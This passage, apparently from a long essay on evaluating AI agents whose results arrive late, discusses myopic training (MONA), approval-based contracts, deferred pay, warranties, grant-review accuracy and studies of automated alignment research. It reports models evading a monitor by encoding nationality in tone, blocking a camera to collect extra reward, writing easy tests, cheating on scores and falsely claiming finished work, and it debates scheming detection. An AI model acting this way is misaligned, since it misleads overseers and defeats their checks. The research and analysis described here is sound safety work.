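The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests that were easy to pass. It scored higher than the MONA version during training but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told both versions to start out as bad programmers, to leave room for improvement,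 and they believe this affected the learning in subtle ways.

In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version performed about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

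The third setting was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera with one box and then collect two rewards instead of one. The agent learned to do this when it was trained to maximize reward over enough future steps, but not when it was trained with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the MONA result and added versions in which a trained model supplies the approval.

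The protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. In the loan setting, a second, fixed model made the decision, and that model's success was used as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality to that model through the tone of its summary.

For slow work, a ban on using outcomes makes little difference, because training would have ended before they arrived. The developer can also spend a long time preparing approval if it is collected before training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects as sources of approval, so the payments company's forecasting panels could supply it.

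But MONA can't make the overseer's forecasts correct. It also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step. A final report that makes unfinished work look complete is probably an example. Farquhar and colleagues say cheating should be easier to detect within one step than across many, if developers keep the steps short enough to judge.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to produce such a move with MONA. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when people could still detect and correct most cheating. This limitation could be serious for the research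 team, since the most important project may not be one that every expert already considers promising.

### Renewing a contract on approval

Suppose a company's staff approve of 80% of the work they get from system A and 70% of the work from system B. A quarter's work by A brings in $1.0 million, and a quarter's work by B brings in $1.5 million, but these results take eighteen months to appear. The company tries both on a small job and then chooses each quarter by approval. About 290 ratings of each system are enough to detect the difference in approval reliably. More ratings would make the company more confident in choosing A, even though A brings in less money.

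The company renews A for six quarters, and A's work brings in $6 million instead of the $9 million that B would have produced. In month eighteen the results of the two small jobs arrive, and the company can switch. If it had tried only A, it would have nothing to compare the result with. Trying B would then take another eighteen months, and the loss would reach $6 million. The company could instead leave a fifth of its work with B from the beginning. That would recover $600,000 over the first six quarters, or lose $600,000 if B turned out to be worse than A by the same amount.

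A may be less able than B, or it may be very able and have learned to put its effort into winning approval. The ratings look the same in both cases. Such a system can stay in use if its faults appear after the next renewal, are small enough to pass for bad luck, and affect a buyer with no other system to compare it with. Catalini and colleagues call output that meets measurable targets but not people's intentions "counterfeit utility".

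Christiano also considers systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, such a system would do well by being useful and looking harmless. If buyers give more work to whichever system seems most straightforward, they reward that appearance. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems like this.

A sudden failure, such as the payments system losing customers' money in its first week, would end the contract quickly. Slow failures can also end it if they become large and buyers can trace them, as with the houses that Zillow's model overvalued.

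### How far reputation helps

Reputation lets a buyer learn from earlier customers. A company that hires an agent a year after the agent's first customers did can see their eighteen-month results after only six months, if those customers publish them and the model hasn't changed.

It also gives the developer a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer earns $1.0 million a quarter from careful work and $1.2 million from work that wins more approval but turns out worse. If a customer traces poor results to the developer, it leaves for good. The developer values next quarter's money 3% less than this quarter's. Careful work then pays better only if the chance of tracing is high enough:

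| Results appear after | Chance of tracing at which careful work pays |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% |
| 18 months | 20% |
| 10 years | 56% |

An eighteen-month delay hardly weakens the incentive. Difficulty in tracing matters more, so reputation should work better for a design that visibly delays the second currency than for prices that add a few pence to each basket. The result also depends on how patient the company is, since a young company that discounts the future by 20% a quarter would need a 64% chance of tracing at eighteen months.

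In this calculation the developer knows which kind of work its system does. If the developer also judges its models by early approval, it may sincerely believe that the better-rated system is better.

### Holding back part of the pay

The buyer can give the developer a stronger reason to find out by delaying payment. In *Only Time Will Tell* (2021), Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp analysed deferred pay for someone whose single action has effects that emerge over time. Waiting gives the buyer better information about what that person did, but it also costs money, because most people and companies ask for more if they have to wait.

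An invented example shows the trade-off. Careful work on the payments design costs the developer $100,000 more than careless work. The company can't see the difference, but it can pay a bonus if the design gets a good verdict at some later date. The bonus must make care worthwhile:

bonus = extra cost of care × 1.2^years ÷ (chance of a good verdict with care − chance without care)

The 1.2 assumes that the developer wants 20% more for each year it waits. The company itself doesn't mind when it pays.

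| Date of the verdict | Good verdict if careful | Good verdict if careless | Bonus needed | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery day | 80% | 75% | $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 3 months | 80% | 70% | $1,047,000 | $837,000 |
| 18 months | 80% | 40% | $329,000 | $263,000 |
| 5 years | 80% | 30% | $498,000 | $398,000 |

Of the four dates, eighteen months gives the best balance between accuracy and delay. The verdict after five years is the most accurate, but the extra accuracy is not worth waiting another three and a half years.

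Hoffmann and colleagues also find that the delay should be shorter if the person has better offers elsewhere. In the example, a developer that could clear $700,000 on another job needs a package worth $800,000 to it today to match that and cover the cost of care. The company would then pay an average of $837,000 if it waited three months for a verdict and $1,052,000 if it waited eighteen. Because it has to offer a large sum anyway, the incentive is strong enough even with weak early evidence.

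Deferred pay helps much less with diffuse outcomes. Suppose the shop chain pays a bonus if its profit beats the forecast. Careful advice costs the adviser £100,000 more and adds 2% to profit, but profit varies by 10% from year to year for other reasons, so careful advice raises the chance of the bonus only from 50% to 58%. The chain would have to pay an average of about £880,000 if the verdict came after one year and £870,000 if it came after four, so waiting three more years would save it almost nothing.

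The developer also has to trust the buyer. The payments company decides how many engineers to assign to the second currency, so it could delay the project and then blame the design. Krafton's attempt to avoid its earnout shows that buyers sometimes try to escape payments that depend on later results.

### Warranties and long liability

Under a warranty, the developer collects its fee on delivery and pays if something goes wrong later. In France, a builder is liable for ten years after the owner accepts a building for damage that weakens it or makes it unfit for use, and the owner doesn't have to prove fault. A 1978 law requires builders to insure this liability. The owner must also buy insurance. The owner's insurer pays for repairs first and then recovers the money from the builder's insurer, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was responsible.

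The insurance matters because a builder, like an AI developer, may go bankrupt within ten years. A company's warranty, unlike a model's track record, stays useful after the company replaces the model.

The price of a warranty can also indicate, on delivery day, how often a developer makes mistakes. In the earlier example, a mistake in how the system stores past transfers cost $20,000 a month for eighteen months. A developer that makes this mistake 10% of the time expects to pay out $36,000 on a full warranty, while one that makes it 2% of the time expects to pay $7,200. The more careful developer can therefore offer the warranty at a lower price, if both know their own error rates. An insurer would struggle to check those rates for a new model, which would have no past claims. Catalini and colleagues still expect the ability to price, insure and guarantee the work of AI agents to become a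 main source of a firm's value.

The French law is workable because surveyors can usually trace a crack to the foundations. The payments company could write a similar warranty for transfers that the system loses or doubles. If the warranty instead promised that the design would be cheaper to maintain than the simpler one, it would lead to a dispute, because nobody would know what the simpler one would have cost to maintain. Full cover also gives the company less reason to look for faults early, so the contract might make it bear part of the loss.

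### Paying for each outcome

Some sellers already charge for results instead of for access to their software. Catalini and colleagues described a shift in that direction in February 2026. The best-known prices are in customer service, where the software company Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It therefore knows within hours or days whether it will be paid.

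An outcome that settles so quickly can still be a poor measure of what the buyer wants. Suppose the shop chain's agent resolves 60,000 conversations a month by this definition, but a tenth of those customers gave up in frustration. The chain pays about $5,900 a month for these failures. If one in ten of the frustrated customers stops shopping there, the chain also loses 600 customers a month, who would have brought in about £47,000 of profit a year.

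Sellers could price slower outcomes the same way but would have to finance the wait for payment. A developer that charges $1 million a quarter and collects each payment eighteen months later would have $6 million outstanding at any time. The developer would also have to agree with each buyer on what would have happened without its agent.

The payments company could divide its contract by how soon each result appears. It could pay most of the fee once the prototype passes its tests, hold back a bonus until the second currency is working, and ask for an insured warranty against lost transfers. The bonus should depend on how many hours the change takes, as recorded in the company's time sheets, and the contract should fix the number of engineers. None of these terms would reward the developer for recommending the simpler design if that would have been cheaper, so the company needs separate advice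 on that choice from someone who earns the same whichever design it picks.

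## Choosing research directions

The research team couldn't write a contract like that, because no single later event would show that it had picked the right project. The chosen project's value will come late and mostly through other people's work, and the other four projects will produce no results to compare it with. The team therefore faces delayed, diffuse and counterfactual outcomes at once.

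Public funders make the same kind of choice thousands of times, and their records give a baseline for judging AI agents.

### How well grant reviewers predict results

At the US National Institutes of Health, a public funder of medical research, panels of scientists score each proposal. It funds proposals in order of score until the year's budget runs out, according to *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, a Boston University interview with the economist Leila Agha.

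Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tracked the publications, citations and patents from more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Better scores still predicted better results after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. According to *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* in Science News, each 10-point worsening in score was associated with a 19% lower chance of producing a high-impact paper and a 14% lower chance of producing a patent.

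Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20% and concluded that the scores predicted productivity poorly. In *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, the same group calls the scores barely better than chance within that range. The article cites two smaller NIH studies, of more than 400 and 1,492 applications, with similar findings.

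Both findings can be right. If about one grant in six gets at least 2.7 times the typical number of citations, a 15% drop in citations for each standard deviation a score worsens amounts to a correlation of about 0.16. Across 130,000 grants, that is nearly 60 standard errors above zero. But if two grants' scores were one standard deviation apart, the better-scored one would get more citations only about 55% of the time. Fang and colleagues looked at a narrower range of scores, where the differences are smaller still.

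If the research team's reviewers were this good, the project they scored highest would be the best of the five about 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. An agent wouldn't have to be very good to match the reviewers, but the team would struggle to find out whether it did. It would take about 300 finished projects to show reliably that an agent's scores beat chance by as much as the reviewers' do.

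These studies cover only funded proposals. Reviewers may be much better at weeding out hopeless ideas than at ranking good ones, but the rejected proposals left no NIH-funded results to check. Citations are also only an indicator of research quality, and a paper can attract many of them because its mistakes are interesting.

### Agents that get a score within the hour

AI agents have done best at research when they could find out quickly whether an idea worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and each group of five agents worked on one way in which small language models fail to, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to the small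 model for about 30 minutes, and got back a score from three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 1.00. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it improved all the others.

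Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' best score is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

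Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to choose a direction. They gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. This is the closest the study comes to the research team's problem, but the agents were choosing a method and not a goal, since people had already picked the failures and the benchmarks. Agents with a human idea could also drop it once they had tried it fairly. An agent that can test many ideas in two days loses a few hours to a poor starting point, whereas the research team would lose eighteen months to a poor choice of project.

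Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating on the quick scores, mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score, though none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a loss of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

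### Agents with an open question

Agents did much worse without a benchmark to measure their progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

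The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. One had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. The other dropped each of its hypotheses after small experiments failed, and wrote a paper reporting that the approach did not work. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

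Small experiments make this pattern likely. Suppose an agent has three good ideas and tests each with an experiment that would miss a real effect 70% of the time. If it drops every idea that fails its first test, it will drop all three 34% of the time (0.7³). Honest agents can make this mistake too. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results.

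The agents asked AI reviewers for comments over many rounds. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record on these two papers.

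The method is limited because it covers only two questions, and because the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a repeat of one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on more papers, with models including Anthropic's newer Opus 5.

The main advantage of this kind of review is speed, because the reviewers had spent months on the same question and could say in days what a stranger might take years to find out. Ordinary peer review is less informative. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of getting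 in by luck, 20 submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

People chose the research questions in both studies. The closest thing to a test of whether models can choose them is the one in which METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

The research team could still have agents spend six days on a small trial of each of its five projects, for at most $15,000 of model use at the budget Kirgis and colleagues set, plus computing. The team should fix the size of each experiment beforehand and decide for itself which projects to drop. The trials would show which projects run into technical trouble early, but little about which one other people will build on.

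### Three kinds of research

Alignment research raises the stakes of this problem, because several AI developers hope to have agents do much of it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Carlsmith's examples | A test of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Predicting internet text more accurately | Chen and colleagues |
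| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and proofs | Biology, physics, mathematics | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate | METR's philosophical arguments |

The categories depend on what evidence is available when someone has to judge the work, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check it with measurements and mathematics, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. He does count a forecast about the distant future, because the people who must judge it can't yet see the outcome. His third category therefore includes the delayed work that the research team and the payments company have to judge.

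Much alignment research is normal science, such as experiments on whether a model hides its intentions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing that part to AI. He worries more about handing over work on overall strategies, new theories of how AI systems might go wrong, and arguments that a system is safe, since people have a weak record of settling disputes when they can't run tests.

### Errors that reviewers miss

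In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if the agents have no hidden aims. They imagine each generation of agents helping people to estimate the chance that the next generation is *scheming*, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that estimate is too optimistic, a developer could release a dangerous system in good faith. Producing the estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they count choosing between research directions among these tasks.

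One argument is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, of which the reviewers catch 9 and miss 41. The number of errors they catch falls by 82%, but the number they miss falls by only 18%.

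Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. They have less evidence that such errors are already hard to find. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples, but concede that people can catch many current errors fairly easily.

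Correct papers can together support a wrong conclusion if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the next model is safe as if it is dangerous. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would put the odds that it is safe at 59,049 to 1. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, the results would look just as reassuring for a dangerous model. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

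### Outcomes that are unsafe to wait for

Most sciences survive errors like these because later results expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on later results to correct its errors, since the result that exposed an error might be a catastrophe.

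Griffin develops this point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute. Researchers often have to choose between more direct feedback and safer feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill someone. Testing it in a dish harms nobody, but researchers may learn little about how it affects patients. Capabilities researchers can get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, because a bad idea leads to a poor benchmark score or a lost sale. Griffin doubts that alignment researchers can get equivalent feedback on the most advanced systems, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence to see what it does.

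The payments company could still correct a mistake that it found eighteen months late. But if people could no longer control an AI system, they might not get to make a better decision later. Deferred pay and warranties would not help either, because there might be nobody left who could collect.

### Testing the judges

Carlsmith, who gives the main reply, thinks people can use the research they can judge to get better at judging the rest. *Scalable oversight* covers methods in which AI systems help people evaluate work, for instance by arguing for opposite answers to a human judge. Researchers can test such a method wherever somebody already knows the answer. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and count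 how many more a reader finds using the method. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next, though this would be expensive.

A developer could also test research taste by training a model on text from before 2005, having it score 300 NIH grants awarded that year, and comparing its scores and the reviewers' scores with how often the resulting papers have been cited. The test would leave out rejected proposals, and the model would be much weaker than one trained on everything, but the developer would have results in months.

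Carlsmith would also study how models carry skills from easy problems to hard ones. If training on the easiest physics problems makes a model reliable on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence of how it will do on problems too hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can't confirm the model is reliable on those problems without being able to judge them. They also think that splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones, as debate does, leaves some judgments on which experts disagree, and that existing methods don't properly recombine the smaller answers when they are correlated.

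Carlsmith gives two further reasons for hope. Companies want AI to do biology and business strategy too, so they will spend heavily on evaluating work that is hard to judge. And the first goal is only research as good as the best human experts', which should be easier to evaluate than superhuman research. He concedes that the solutions for other fields may come too late, and that an error in a safety argument could do far more harm than a failed experiment. People could also protect themselves by trusting AI-written research less, but they would then benefit less from it.

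The plan also needs agents that can do empirical research at the level of top experts, and the two rejected papers suggest that agents were not yet that good in mid-2026. Agents have made more progress on work with a clear score. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only failures that people had already described.

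The two sides want many of the same experiments but disagree about how far success in them would carry over. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, research results too recent for a model to have seen, and a team that hides errors for another team to find.

To make the optimistic case, researchers would have to show that a method helps non-experts reach the same verdicts as experts on conceptual questions as well as technical ones, and that it keeps working when an agent has learned to get errors past reviewers. They would need many trials, because even if reviewers missed none of 300 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. The planted errors would also have to resemble those that agents make.

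The pessimistic case also needs measurements, because Bowkis and colleagues have so far mostly argued, rather than shown, that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones. They could collect research papers with known errors, some written by people and some by agents, and ask reviewers to find the errors without knowing who wrote each paper. If reviewers caught 70% of the human errors and 50% of the AI ones, about 90 papers of each kind, with one error apiece, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Bowkis and colleagues would also have to show that the gap persists when reviewers have AI help and widens as agents improve.
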